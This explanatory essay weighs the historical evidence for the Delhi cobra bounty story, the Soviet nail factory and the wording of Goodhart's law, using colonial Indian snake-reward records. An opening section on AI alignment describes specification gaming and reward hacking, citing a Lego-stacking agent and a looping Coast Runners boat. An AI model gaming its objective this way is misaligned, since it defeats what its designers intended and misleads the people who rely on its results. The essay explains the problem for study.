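# The cobra effect, the Soviet nail factory and the wording of Goodhart's law: what the sources show

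## Perverse incentives, proxies and degrees of historical evidence

A perverse incentive is a reward or penalty that leads people to act against its purpose. Economists have many examples, and people who explain AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend) often borrow two of them, along with a maxim. According to the first story, the British in colonial Delhi paid for dead cobras, residents bred cobras for the money, and the city ended up with more snakes than before. In the second, a Soviet factory met its quota for nails by making useless ones, or in one popular version a single giant nail. The maxim, often given as the moral of such stories, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and it is usually attributed to the British economist Charles Goodhart.

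The sources for the cobra and nail factory stories are weak, and Goodhart did not write the popular wording of his law. The general idea of perverse incentives still holds up reasonably well, since people do game payments and some of the cases are well documented. But anyone who bases an argument on the stories needs to know which parts of them happened.

Alignment writers have good reason to like these stories. The technical version of the problem involves reward functions and optimisation, but most people have met someone who obeys the letter of a rule and defeats its point. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind, mentions King Midas and a student who copies his homework before it discusses robots. The paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares reward hacking to corporate lawyers finding legal ways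 round a tax, because through this comparison "we can see more easily how reward hacking by AI may come about".

The stories probably also make the stakes seem higher, because a city full of released cobras sounds like a policy disaster. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most examples in the earlier AI literature are benign and that designers can typically fix the objective. A simulated boat going round in circles, for example, hurts nobody.

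Writers differ in how much they warn readers that these stories may not be true. *AI Safety 101*, an online course text, tells the nail factory story without a caveat. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls it a "colorful (albeit apocryphal)" example. *AI Safety II*, a Synthesis AI blog post, retells the cobra story, adds that it seems to be an exaggeration, and asks why people don't use a better-documented example, such as the 1902 bounty on rats in Hanoi.

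### Goals, proxies and bounties

Suppose a company runs a telephone helpline with the goal of solving customers' problems. Nobody at the company can directly observe whether a problem has been solved, since a customer whose router still drops out every evening may give up. The phone software does count closed calls, so management watches that count. The count is a proxy, which is something that someone measures or pays for in place of the goal.

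Now management offers its agents fifty pence for every call the software logs as closed. This is a bounty, a fixed payment for each piece of proof that someone hands in. The log entry serves as proof here, as a dead snake or a rat's tail does in the historical cases.

For a while the bounty may work as management hoped, with agents chatting less and solving more routine problems. But an agent can also earn more by cutting off anyone whose problem looks difficult, or by offering a quick fix that fails by the afternoon. Once agents do this, the payment is a perverse incentive. Cutting people off leaves their problems unchanged, but bad fixes generate new calls, each worth another fifty pence, so the payment increases what the helpline exists to reduce. The German economist Horst Siebert named this special case the "cobra effect" in 2001, after the Delhi story.

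As is typical, the count of closed calls was a reasonable measure before anyone paid for it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes the general pattern, in which B is a practical approximation that correlates with a desired objective A. Optimizing for B improves A at first, but past some point the correlation breaks down, and A gets worse while B keeps rising.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the problem in AI, gives a more exact condition: a proxy is misspecified whenever it ranks options differently from the true objective. The helpline's count of closed calls fails this test. Suppose that in an hour an agent can handle either one long call that fixes the router or two short calls that fix nothing. The long call is better by problems solved, 1 to 0, but worse by calls closed, 1 to 2. This fault in the proxy does no harm as long as agents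 never think of the second option, but it starts to matter when they have a reason to look for it.

### Specification gaming and reward hacking

Specification gaming is behaviour by an AI system that satisfies the literal objective it was given without achieving what its designers intended. In one case that Krakovna and colleagues describe, the designers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block upside down instead of stacking it.

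Reward hacking is specification gaming in which the system obtains a high reward signal (the number that training pushes it to increase) in a way its designers did not intend. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course, and it went round in circles hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms, while *AI Safety 101* uses "reward hacking" only for specification gaming in systems trained on rewards. The narrower sense is more useful because it keeps "specification gaming" as a separate term for the broader problem.

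The definitions differ more substantially over how bad the result has to be. Under the DeepMind definition, the system only has to miss the intended outcome. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical text on training by reward, includes a stricter formal definition that Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022, under which a reward function is hackable when optimising it can decrease the true reward. In the cobra story the problem gets worse, so the story needs more evidence than one in which people merely collected money for nothing.

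### Degrees of historical evidence

An event is documented when people in a position to know recorded it in a source that others can find and check. Treasury accounts, a signed order or a report by the official who ran the scheme would all qualify. Bounties tend to leave such records because somebody has to account for the money.

A contemporary rumour is a claim that people of the time reported as hearsay or suspicion, with no case shown. For example, *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, an archive investigation by the Indian snake-rescue and conservation group Friends of Snakes Society, found a British newspaper of 1873 that reported cobra breeding in Madras with the words "It was alleged". That is good evidence that the suspicion was circulating in 1873, but much weaker evidence that anyone bred a cobra, and repetition by later writers doesn't strengthen it.

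Satire is a separate kind of evidence. A cartoon of a helpline agent slamming down the phone on a customer shows that the cartoonist expected readers to recognise this kind of agent. It may exaggerate something real, but the cartoonist never claimed that this particular agent existed. If somebody retells the joke without saying it was one, people may take it as fact.

An untraced story is one that people tell as fact although nobody has found an adequate source for it. Such a story often has many citations, but each leads to another writer who treated it as common knowledge.

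A misattributed quotation is a real quotation credited to the wrong person. *Elephant in the Room* (2024), a paper on the models that score AI outputs during training, puts the sentence about measures and targets in quotation marks above Charles Goodhart's name. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) attributes the same wording to a 1997 work by Strathern. The misattribution doesn't make the sentence less true, but readers who think Goodhart wrote it will also think it states what he argued in 1975, which was narrower.

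Untraced stories are usually called "apocryphal", which many readers take to mean "false". The word means that a story lacks adequate support, so the story may still be true. *Cobra skin and rat tails*, a 2019 column in the Indian magazine The Week, says there is "little historical evidence to establish" the Delhi story. Friends of Snakes Society goes much further and concludes that the events "almost certainly never happened". To support that stronger conclusion, there must be positive evidence against the story (for example, that the factory did not exist or that the animal will not breed in a cage), or the absence of records must itself count against it.

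Missing records count when the event would have left some and when somebody has looked for them. Both conditions come in degrees, and a little probability theory shows how they combine. Let *r* be the chance that the event, if it happened, left a record that survives, and *s* the chance that the search would have found that record. If the event never happened, the search comes back empty (setting aside forged or mistaken records). If it did happen, the search still comes back empty with probability 1 − *rs*. So an empty search changes the odds as follows:

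odds after the search = odds before the search × (1 − *rs*)

In an invented example, the odds start even, the event had a 90% chance of leaving a surviving record, and the search had an 80% chance of finding it. The multiplier is then 0.28, and the probability that the event happened falls from 50% to about 22%. If the event had a 10% chance of leaving a record, the same search lowers the probability only to 48%. If nobody has searched, *s* is zero and the silence doesn't change the probability.

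In the cobra story, the lack of records is fairly strong evidence against a large fraud that the government exposed, but almost no evidence against petty cheating. Friends of Snakes Society searched newspapers from 1868 to 1894 and government proceedings, and found no breeding operation and no prosecution. The newspapers of the time reported snake rewards in Madras down to the sixpence. It is hard to believe that they would have missed a breeding industry big enough to wreck such a scheme, especially after the government uncovered it. A villager who kept three snakes in a pot until the reward office opened could easily have left no trace. The search was also limited because the group's list of sources contains no newspapers in Indian languages.

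### Five claims in a bounty story

People tell a bounty story as if it were one fact, but it makes at least five claims.

1. The scheme existed in the place that the story names. A bounty in Madras does not put one in Delhi.
2. People gamed it, meaning that at least someone collected the payment in a way that defeated its purpose.
3. The gaming was large. Almost any payment attracts a few cheats, and a few cheats don't make a policy failure.
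4. The payer found out and cancelled the scheme because of it. Schemes also end because the money runs out or a new official arrives.
5. The problem ended worse than it began.

Accounts can establish whether a scheme existed, and a single well-recorded case is enough to show that somebody gamed it. Showing how widespread the gaming was is harder, because it requires at least a rough estimate of the share of payments that went to cheats. The best evidence for the cancellation is the order itself, preferably with the reason stated, though officials may have had other reasons that they did not record.

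The claim that things ended up worse is the hardest to establish. It requires roughly comparable counts from before and after the scheme, and a reason to blame the bounty rather than a wet year or a change in how people reported snakebites. Few governments have counted wild snakes, so the lack of figures is weak evidence for or against the claim, and a storyteller can add it without risk of being contradicted.

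Showing that people game payments requires only a scheme and a recorded case of gaming. To show that a payment can enlarge the problem it targets, an argument also needs the fifth claim, which has the least evidence in most tellings. The nail story involves a production target rather than a bounty, but it raises similar questions about which factory was involved, which plan it was working under and how many useless nails it made.

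A story can be right on some of these claims and wrong on others. Suppose the helpline's payroll shows that it paid the fifty pence for a year, two disciplinary letters show that two agents cut callers off, and the minutes show that the finance director ended the payments to save money. Ten years later a management trainer tells an audience that the agents hung up on everybody, that the company had to scrap the scheme, and that it ended up with more angry customers than before. The trainer is right that the company made the payments and that agents hung up on callers, but has exaggerated the scale and given the wrong reason for the scheme's end. Nobody ever counted the angry customers. A sceptic who checks the story will probably start with the payroll, find that the payments were real, and believe the rest.

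Readers can easily make the same mistake with the cobra story. The Friends of Snakes Society cites official rewards for killing snakes in many provinces of British India, so anyone who looks up whether the British paid for dead snakes will find that they did.

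## The Delhi cobra bounty and the records of British India

In the full version of the Delhi story, the bounty works at first, and residents bring in plenty of dead cobras. Then some residents start breeding cobras because it is easier than hunting them. When the administration drops the bounty, the breeders release their now worthless cobras, and the city ends up with more snakes.

Accounts differ on why the bounty ended. In the version that Friends of Snakes Society set out to check, the government found out about the breeding and cancelled the payments. In economist Bibek Debroy's column in The Week, residents hand in cobra skins, and the administration scraps the scheme after running out of ideas for what to do with them. Neither version includes a year, a rate of payment or an official's name.

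Nobody has produced a record of a cobra bounty in Delhi. The documents that Friends of Snakes Society cites concern Madras, Bombay, Bengal, Bangalore and the central government. The closest match is an ordinary provincial reward. Delhi was then in the Punjab, where the government paid two annas a snake (sixteen annas made a rupee). That rate comes from a table in *Destruction of life by wild animals and venomous snakes in India*, an 1878 paper by Sir Joseph Fayrer, president of the India Office's Medical Board. Friends of Snakes Society reprints the table. A Delhi resident could therefore probably have claimed money for a dead cobra, but the reward covered the whole province, and nothing in the records connects it with an alarm about cobras in the city. This is the best support available for the first of the five claims, that the scheme existed in the place the story names.

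### The schemes that did exist

The best-recorded scheme was in the Madras Presidency, a province covering much of southern India. In 1872 its government offered two annas, or threepence, for every poisonous snake. The Friends of Snakes Society found the results in the Morning Advertiser, a London newspaper, of 23 September 1873. The government paid 18 shillings and sixpence for 74 snakes in March 1872, and £5,313 for 425,057 snakes in March 1873. Over the full year it paid £15,728 for more than 1.25 million.

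These sums agree. Seventy-four snakes at threepence each come to 222 pence, or 18 shillings and sixpence. At 240 pence to the pound, a pound paid for 80 snakes, so 425,057 snakes should have cost £5,313, and £15,728 should have paid for 1,258,240 snakes. The newspaper therefore probably copied the official figures correctly. The agreement doesn't show that the snakes were real, because a clerk who invented snakes would also have calculated the bounty at threepence each.

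Wild snakes could easily have supplied the year's total of 425,057, even though the rise from 74 a month looks suspiciously like the result of breeding. The presidency covered roughly 140,000 square miles, so the total was about three snakes per square mile. Dr Edward Nicholson, who ran the reward scheme in nearby Bangalore, estimated that the region had around 1,000 cobras per square mile, according to a Times of India report cited by Friends of Snakes Society. Even if he overestimated tenfold, the hunters needed to catch fewer than one cobra in ten. The Morning Advertiser noted that the count would have trebled if every part of the presidency had been equally zealous.

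On 28 May 1873 the Madras Government halved the reward to one anna and limited it to cobras. This is the closest thing in the records to the cancellation in the story, and Friends of Snakes Society concludes that the reason was plainly money. That is probably right, though the evidence is a journalist's guess that the government "seems to have repented of its liberality". The terms of the order are better evidence, because a government that had just uncovered a cobra-breeding fraud would hardly have kept paying for cobras while it stopped paying for every other snake.

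Nicholson began in Bangalore in 1873 with a much higher reward, eight annas for each cobra. John O'Brien's *Destruction of Venomous Snakes in India* (British Library, 2012) describes the results from the India Office records. As word spread, people brought in more and more snakes, and one group of villages hunted so keenly that they delivered bags of as many as 20 cobras. After Nicholson cut the reward to three annas, far fewer snakes arrived. People responded to the price, as economists would expect, but in this case by changing how hard they worked to catch wild snakes.

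In Bengal hardly anyone responded. The Friend of India and Statesman, quoted by Friends of Snakes Society, called the trial an "almost complete failure" in December 1874. The government had chosen the six months from November, when few snakes are about. It paid two annas, roughly a day's wage for ordinary work, but catching cobras was dangerous and might well produce nothing. In Howrah the catcher had to take the cobra alive and carry it to a government station several hours away. Most divisions reported no cobras, and the districts that took part reported totals such as 3, 11 and 21.

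Bombay had the longest-running scheme. It began offering rewards more than fifteen years before Madras and was still paying for snakes in the twentieth century. Fayrer's *On Serpent-Worship and on the Venomous Snakes of India* (1892) gives the official returns for 1889, which allow a rough estimate of what each province spent per snake.

| Province | Snakes destroyed in 1889 | Rewards (rupees) | Average per snake (annas) |
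|---|---|---|---|
| Bombay | 433,795 | 7,848 | 0.3 |
| Punjab | 68,501 | 8,232 | 1.9 |
| Bengal | 41,189 | 3,439 | 1.3 |
| North-West Provinces and Oudh | 25,663 | 3,137 | 2.0 |
| Central Provinces | 1,395 | 558 | 6.4 |
| Madras | 340 | 49 | 2.3 |
| All British India | 578,415 | 23,556 | 0.7 |

Bombay accounted for three quarters of the snakes and spent the least on each. The averages are rough, because officials may have counted snakes for which they paid no reward. Madras, which had once paid for more than a million snakes in a year, recorded 340 in 1889 and none in 1890.

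The returns also suggest an error in the table of 1878 rates that Friends of Snakes Society reprints. The table lists a reward of two rupees a snake for the North-West Provinces, but officials there spent about two annas a snake in 1889, a sixteenth as much. Either the province had cut its reward drastically by then, or somebody wrote rupees instead of annas.

### The breeding claim from 1873 to 1892

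The earliest breeding claim that Friends of Snakes Society found is from 1873, in the same Morning Advertiser article as the Madras figures. The writer reported it as hearsay ("It was alleged") and apparently didn't believe it, since he added in the same sentence that so much of the country was uncultivated scrub that there was no real limit to the number of snakes people could catch.

In the report on Bangalore that the British Library summarises, Nicholson predicted that a low reward would make no noticeable difference to the number of cobras. He thought a high one would send people to distant places to find cobras, which they would keep alive "until required for the market". The government would then spend without limit, and Bangalore would have nearly as many cobras as ever. Nicholson was well placed to predict this, since he had seen the bags of cobras arrive, but he was describing a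 trade in wild snakes and did not mention breeding. He recommended leaving local people to kill cobras or not as they pleased, and the Chief Commissioner of Mysore agreed.

By December 1876 the allegation had grown and was now about Bengal. The Driffield Times, a local newspaper in Yorkshire, reported an insinuation that "the wily Hindoo" was breeding snakes on a large scale and had reared nine-tenths of the dead cobras in his back yard. The newspaper gave no source, and the passage reads like a joke at the supposed breeder's expense, so it is even weaker evidence than the hearsay of 1873.

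Friends of Snakes Society tries to refute the insinuation with arithmetic. The Driffield Times put the number of cobras killed in Bengal in 1875 at 82,391, so nine-tenths would mean more than 74,000 cobras in back yards, which the group finds absurd. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a cobra lays twenty to thirty eggs, according to Fayrer, so about 3,000 clutches would produce that many hatchlings, and Bengal had over sixty million people. The group also asks how breeding could have raised the scheme's collection from only dozens of snakes in 1874 to 82,391 a year later. But the group itself points out that the 1874 trial missed the snake season, which explains the increase without breeding, since a full year that included the rains would bring in far more wild snakes.

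Officials in Bombay took the idea that people might breed snakes for the reward more seriously. On 23 April 1877 the Bombay Government reviewed its returns for the previous year, in which the district of Ratnagiri had destroyed 140,828 snakes and neighbouring Satara 9,980. Snakebite was still killing many more people than wild animals were, but the government decided against raising the rewards because this would "put a premium on breeding them". The resolution, which Friends of Snakes Society located in the National Archives of India, mentions no breeder and no inquiry. It is a forecast, and it gave the government a reason not to spend more. If officials kept the reward low because they expected breeding, they avoided the mistake described in the Delhi story.

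Ten years later officials were still hearing the rumour, now about those same two districts. The Bombay Government asked the Bombay Natural History Society whether people there frequently bred snakes for the reward. The society's honorary secretary, Phipson, in *Snake-Breeding for the Government Reward* (1887), called it "highly improbable" and said that a Mr Vidal thoroughly agreed. He considered the four poisonous species in the area:

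- Cobras had never bred in captivity, as far as he knew.
- Russell's vipers and saw-scaled vipers bear live young, and he doubted that anyone could breed them outside a very carefully built snake house.
- Kraits were uncommon there.

This expert opinion is the best evidence against large-scale breeding, but Friends of Snakes Society oversells it by calling it an investigation and its conclusion unequivocal. In the printed letter, Phipson does not mention visiting either district or questioning anyone who collected rewards. He bases his view that breeding was unlikely on what he knew about snakes in captivity. The group also leaves out the last lines of the published note, in which the naturalists' own journal treats the question as open, adding that District Officers "frequently refer to rumours" of such practices and that it would be good to find out the truth soon.

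Fayrer reached the same conclusion in an official note of 24 November 1891, arguing that snakes grow too slowly for breeding them ever to be profitable. He wrote that he would "again urge" this, so he must have argued it before. The Home Department in Calcutta sent his note to the provincial governments in January 1892. By then the breeding claim had evidently become a standard objection to rewards.

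Fayrer's support for rewards makes him a less reliable witness on breeding, which he thought implausible. Opponents of rewards were using the breeding claim against them, which gave him a strong motive to dismiss it. Friends of Snakes Society instead treats his support for rewards as making him an especially good witness. His argument also has a gap, because the time a snake takes to grow only matters if the reward office insists on full-grown snakes, and Phipson took it for granted that people could claim for hatchlings and newborn vipers.

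In March 1892 Fayrer had to defend his view in the discussion after his paper on serpent worship. Surgeon-General Beatson, who had spent thirty years as a medical officer in India, said he believed that rewards led people to keep and breed snakes. "That would not pay," Fayrer replied. Beatson answered that he had heard of it being done. He also thought he remembered reading about a collector (the official in charge of a district) who had paid for so many dead snakes that he didn't know how to dispose of them. Both stories are hearsay. The second resembles the detail of the unwanted skins in Debroy's version of the Delhi story, but nobody has shown a connection.

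Another speaker that evening, a Mr Leonard, congratulated the government on killing half a million snakes a year in Bengal. Fayrer's paper had given that figure for the whole of British India, and Bengal's share was about 41,000. Leonard put the figure in the wrong place within a single meeting, so people retelling the bounty story over the following century could easily have moved it to Delhi from somewhere else.

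### Later reports that officials had discovered breeders

None of these writers claimed that anyone had caught a breeder. Two later writers came close to claiming this, and Friends of Snakes Society discusses neither of them.

The first is in *The Indian Census* (1902), a short Auckland Star article on official Indian statistics. It reports that people in India killed 87,910 snakes in 1900 and received 3,218 rupees for them, but that the rewards had led to a "flourishing and profitable industry in snake rearing". The article draws on an India Office statistical abstract, though it's unclear whether the remark about rearing comes from the abstract or from the journalist.

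The second is *About Snakes and Tigers*, a chapter from *Modern India*, a travel book of the early 1900s. The chapter, written with access to official returns from Lord Curzon's government, reports that the rewards for animals and snakes in 1901–02 were the lowest for many years. It attributes this to the discovery that "certain enterprising persons" were breeding snakes and collecting considerable sums. It adds that claimants would in future have to prove that their snakes had been wild.

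These two reports deserve more weight than the earlier gossip because both writers used official figures and wrote of breeding as something established. But the 3,218 rupees in the Auckland Star were the snake rewards for the whole of British India, about £215 at the exchange rate of the time. Even if breeders had reared every one of those snakes, they would have shared only that sum, so it is hard to describe breeding as a flourishing industry.

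The chapter's figures are also inconsistent. *About Snakes and Tigers* gives the reward as one dollar for every snake skin. At that rate, the 69,668 snakes of 1901–02 would have cost more than twice the $33,270 that the government paid for snakes and wild animals combined. It also attributes the fall in payments to the discovery of the breeders. The total had averaged about $36,000 a year over the decade, so it fell by around $2,700, but all the snake rewards in 1900 came to only a little over $1,000. Snake rewards had shrunk long before the supposed discovery. Fayrer recorded 19,004 rupees in 1890, almost six times the figure for 1900.

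Officials may have caught some breeders around 1901, and both writers may have exaggerated the business. If the government changed its rules of proof, an order or annual review should record the change. The modern search by Friends of Snakes Society found nothing, but the newspapers it consulted stop at 1894 and the latest official file on its list dates from 1892, so that result is almost no evidence about 1901. The two reports may also go back to a single remark in an official summary, in which case they count as one piece of evidence.

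The claim had reached the House of Commons by April 1907. In a written question in Hansard (1907), the official record of Parliament, a Mr Rees assumed that rewards encouraged professional snake charmers to breed poisonous snakes, and asked whether the government might save the money. John Morley, the Secretary of State for India, did not comment on the breeding, and replied that local governments could offer what rewards they liked and that the total did not usually exceed £200 a year. His reply was an obvious place to mention a recent fraud if his officials had known of one, but he may not have thought £200 a year worth an inquiry.

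The modern investigation, a report by Friends of Snakes Society, has not been peer reviewed, and the group has an interest in the outcome because it wants people to stop using the term "cobra effect". The report's quotations seem dependable. Its extracts from the 1887 letter match the journal, Fayrer said much the same in 1892 as in the note it quotes from 1891, and the Madras calculations are correct. It also gives file numbers for the official documents, so others can check them. Its conclusions, however, go further than this evidence supports. The report shows that the early evidence for breeding consists of rumour and prediction, which is enough to reject the full Delhi story but not the later reports.

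### Eggs, pregnant vipers and other ways to earn a reward

Phipson thought the breeding rumours had grown out of a real practice. He stated as fact that "junglemen" often collected snakes' eggs, kept them until they hatched and claimed the reward if the young were poisonous. He gave no particular case, but his account is the nearest thing to an observation in the whole dispute. He also wrote that it was quite possible that people sometimes caught a pregnant saw-scaled viper and held her briefly to claim for the young as well.

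Whether hatching eggs counts as gaming depends on what would have happened to the snakes otherwise. Someone who digs up a clutch of 25 cobra eggs, hatches them and hands over the young has removed 25 cobras from the neighbourhood, which is what the government was paying for. The government may have overpaid, because many hatchlings would have died young in the wild, but the payment has not made the problem worse. This is presumably why Phipson thought officials should encourage the practice.

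The pregnant viper is a slightly worse bargain for the government. If her captor waits until she gives birth, he removes the same snakes as if he had killed her on the first day, but he collects a reward for each one instead of a single reward for the mother. This is a mild form of gaming, because the government pays more and gets nothing extra. In both practices, snakes may also escape before anyone kills them.

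Nicholson's trade in cobras from distant places would have completely defeated the purpose of the Bangalore reward, since the government would have paid for snakes that posed no danger to anyone in Bangalore. It would also have been cheap to run. Fayrer wrote that cobras can live in captivity for weeks or even months without food or water. But such a trade only moves existing snakes, and the cobra effect in its strict sense requires breeding, which produces snakes that would not otherwise exist.

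These practices could look much the same from the outside. The Howrah rules required people to bring cobras to the government station alive. In Bangalore, according to the British Library, people preferred to bring Nicholson live snakes and let him kill them because they objected to killing an animal that had done them no harm. A District Officer who found a pot of live cobras or a batch of hatchlings in a village might well have taken the owner for a breeder. Nobody recorded such a mistake, but it would explain why so many officials had heard of snake breeding and none could name a breeder.

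There is firmer evidence for other kinds of abuse. At the 1892 meeting Fayrer complained that the government was wasting money on harmless snakes, although he thought the four or five dangerous kinds were easy to recognise. The Friends of Snakes Society acknowledges that his 1878 paper documents officials falsifying records or paying inflated claims in earlier wildlife bounty schemes. This supports a weak form of the second of the five claims, that people gamed the bounties of British India, but the recorded cheats were officials, who had no need to breed anything.

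Friends of Snakes Society also argues against the rumour on the grounds that governments paid for dead tigers and wolves, often far more than for snakes, yet it found no accusation that Indians were breeding those animals. It takes this as a sign that the snake story came from the colonial imagination. The tone of the Driffield Times supports that, but the difference also has a simpler explanation. Cobras are far easier to breed in secret than tigers, because a villager can hatch their eggs in a pot.

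### Releases, and deaths from snakebite

No source from the period describes breeders releasing their snakes. Even the two writers who treated the breeding industry as fact do not say what happened to the snakes. The account in *About Snakes and Tigers* ends with the government responding by asking for proof that the snakes were wild.

People did release cobras in British India, but for reasons unrelated to a bounty. Many Hindus revered the cobra, and Fayrer described how a household that could no longer put up with one might have it caught, carried to a field in an earthen jar and set free. According to the British Library, the District Officer at Jaunpur, in the North-Western Provinces, reported that even a professional snake-catcher would not take a troublesome snake without a promise to spare its life.

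The last claim is that the problem ended worse than it began. There are no counts of wild snakes, so the nearest available measure is the number of people who died of snakebite. British Library figures for the Madras Presidency show that snakebite deaths rose from 1,033 in 1871–72 to 2,094 in 1872–73, the year in which the government paid for more than a million dead snakes. Deaths from wild animals such as tigers, which no one suggests people were breeding, rose from 227 to 519 over the same two years. Since both numbers roughly doubled, the most likely explanation is that officials had begun to record deaths more thoroughly.

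The same problem affects the figures for the whole country. A table in an answer of 11 April in Hansard (1907) shows recorded snakebite deaths rising from 15,819 in 1876 to 22,480 in 1889, while the reward schemes were in full operation. Yet in 1878 Fayrer already believed that the true number was above 20,000 a year and that the returns were very imperfect. Better recording may therefore explain most of the later rise. The table's compilers warned that the returns were probably not very accurate, because they rested on unskilled diagnosis. Contemporaries also suspected that some families poisoned a relative and blamed a snake.

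Critics at the time complained that the rewards were useless, a different objection from the one in the cobra story. The Spectator observed in August 1889 that the annual loss of life stayed fairly constant and that the government's payments did nothing to reduce it. Later figures support this. Between 1889 and 1900, the number of snakes destroyed across British India fell by 85%, but recorded deaths hardly changed, going from 22,480 to 22,393, even though the population had grown.

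If breeders had kept large stocks of snakes and released them as reward payments fell, the effect should be easiest to see in Bombay, which had the biggest scheme and the most persistent rumours. In 1890, by Fayrer's figures, Bombay destroyed 406,092 snakes and paid 7,136 rupees in rewards. In 1904, according to the Bombay Presidency's annual administration report (1905), it destroyed 18,022 and paid 152 rupees. Snakebite killed 1,075 people there in 1890 and 1,129 in 1904.

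## How the cobra rumour became the "cobra effect"

In the early twentieth century Mark Twain, who had toured India in 1896, used the breeding claim in his autobiography as part of a joke about bounties in general. The flies in his house in Hartford, Connecticut, were once so bad that his wife offered George, the butler, a bounty on every fly he killed, and the children saw a chance to get rich. Twain thought any government could have warned her what would happen, because when officials pay for the scalps of wolves in America, rabbits in Australia or snakes in India, "every patriot goes to raising them".

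Twain mentions no city or particular scheme, and nobody in his version releases any snakes. The remark is worthless as evidence about India, since he was joking and didn't claim to know of a breeder. But he evidently expected American readers to see the point without an explanation. He also went further than the officials had. Nicholson had predicted that a high reward would leave Bangalore with nearly as many cobras as ever, but in Twain's joke the bounty produces more snakes, the idea that Siebert later named.

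After that there is a gap of about ninety years. Friends of Snakes Society writes that people have repeated the allegation for 150 years, but it cites nothing between a newspaper of 1894 and Siebert's book of 2001. The story may have survived by word of mouth or through Twain, or somebody could have thought of it independently, because it is an easy joke to invent. In Terry Pratchett's comic fantasy novel *Soul Music* (1994), which a reader quotes in the comments on Boing Boing's *The Cobra Effect*, a city council offers twenty pence for every rat's tail. Rats become scarcer for a week or two, but then people queue up with tails, the treasury starts to empty, and the city's ruler says to tax the rat farms.

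The earliest source cited for the full Delhi story, including the release of the cobras, is Christian Schwarz's *NCD Implementation Guide*, a church-growth manual from 1996. "NCD" stands for Natural Church Development. According to Hunter's *Examining the “Natural Church Development” Project*, Schwarz and a team of German church leaders drew up a questionnaire and used it to survey 1,000 churches.

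The citation to page 126 of the guide is second-hand. It comes from page 326 of Leslie Brickman's *Preparing the 21st Century Church*, published in 2002, after Siebert had named the effect. If Brickman reported Schwarz accurately, another German had published the Delhi story five years before Siebert's book, which would suggest that the two men heard it from a common source. But Brickman may have cited Schwarz for a nearby point about plans that backfire and taken the cobras from somewhere else. The 1996 date is unconfirmed until someone quotes page 126.

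### Siebert's book

The effect takes its name from *Der Kobra-Effekt* (2001), which Horst Siebert published while he was head of the Kiel Institute for the World Economy. The book is about economic policy and uses the cobras as an illustration. Its subtitle translates as "how to avoid wrong turns in economic policy", and its library subject headings include Germany, the market economy, asymmetric information and *Ordnungspolitik*, the German term for policy on the rules within which markets operate.

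Heissenberger's *Der Kobra-Effekt* (2013), a short magazine article in German, is probably the closest retelling to Siebert's, and it links the anecdote directly to his book. In her version, India is suffering from a plague of cobras, and the British governor offers a bounty for each venomous snake killed. Indians breed snakes instead of hunting them. When the breeding is discovered, the governor withdraws the bounty, and the breeders release their now useless snakes. Heissenberger doesn't mention Delhi. She describes Siebert as having taken up the anecdote, which implies that it was already circulating. She defines the effect as an incentive that produces exactly the opposite of its intended result.

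Siebert's source for the cobra story is harder to establish. Friends of Snakes Society accuses him of never checking the sources, and this is probably true. The 2002 edition of his book has 303 pages and a two-page bibliography, which leaves little room to cite colonial archives. But the group doesn't quote the book to support its charge, so its readers can't tell whether Siebert presented the episode as fact or as a story that people tell. He deserves less blame if he only borrowed an anecdote to introduce an argument about German policy, because he wouldn't have been claiming to have researched it.

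### What the retellings changed

The story reached a much larger audience in October 2012 through the American radio programme and podcast Freakonomics, which grew out of the popular economics books by Steven Levitt and Stephen Dubner. Vikas Mehrotra, who teaches finance at the University of Alberta, told it to Dubner without giving a date or a source, and attributed the scheme to "the British governor, or whoever, the person in charge in Delhi". Mehrotra introduced the cobra effect as a term that economists already used, so he was probably repeating an existing version set in Delhi.

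Other outlets passed it on. Four days after the episode, the widely read political blog The Dish reprinted Mehrotra's account in *When A Bounty Produces A Bounty* (2012). When Levitt and Dubner published their third book, *Think Like a Freak*, the news site Business Insider tied a video to it, Silverstein and Rega's *Beware The 'Cobra Effect'*.

A second line of retellings runs through Wikipedia. A parish blog post, Trinity Cheriton's *The Cobra Effect and Unintended Consequences for the Church* (2015), tells the Delhi story in almost the same words as the encyclopedia. It says that "enterprising persons" began to breed cobras for the income. More than a century earlier, the travel book *Modern India* had reported that "certain enterprising persons" were breeding snakes. The two shared words are very weak evidence of the missing link between the colonial reports and the modern story, because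 "enterprising" is the obvious word for such people.

The story then entered academic economics. Lucas and Fuller (2018) begin the abstract of *Bounties, Grants, and Market-Making Entrepreneurship* with the Delhi bounty. They carefully call the story an "anecdote" at first, but four sentences later they call it "the incident". They also say the anecdote originated during British rule. This is true of the breeding, but no source from the period includes the story's ending.

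These versions agree that the breeders released their cobras and that the problem got worse. They disagree about much of the rest.

| Telling | Place | What people handed in | Why the payments ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freakonomics, 2012 | Delhi | Cobra skins | Too many skins were arriving |
| Heissenberger, 2013 | India | Each venomous snake killed | The breeding came to light |
| Trinity Cheriton, 2015 | Delhi | Dead cobras | The government learned of the breeding |
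| Lucas and Fuller, 2018 | Delhi | Cobra tails | The government discovered the breeding |
| The Week, 2019 | Delhi | Cobra skins | Officials didn't know what to do with the skins |

In Mehrotra's and Debroy's versions, people hand in skins, and the officials never find out about the breeding. Debroy also goes on to discuss the rats of Hanoi, as the podcast does, so he probably worked from the podcast or something derived from it. The tails in Lucas and Fuller may also come from the Hanoi story, which is often told alongside the cobra story. People in Hanoi really did hand in tails. In Historic UK's *The Cobra Effect*, people have to hand in the whole body.

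A bounty claimant can cut off an animal's tail and release the animal, but he has to kill it to produce a skin or a carcass. A writer who changes skins to tails therefore makes a second kind of fraud possible, probably without noticing.

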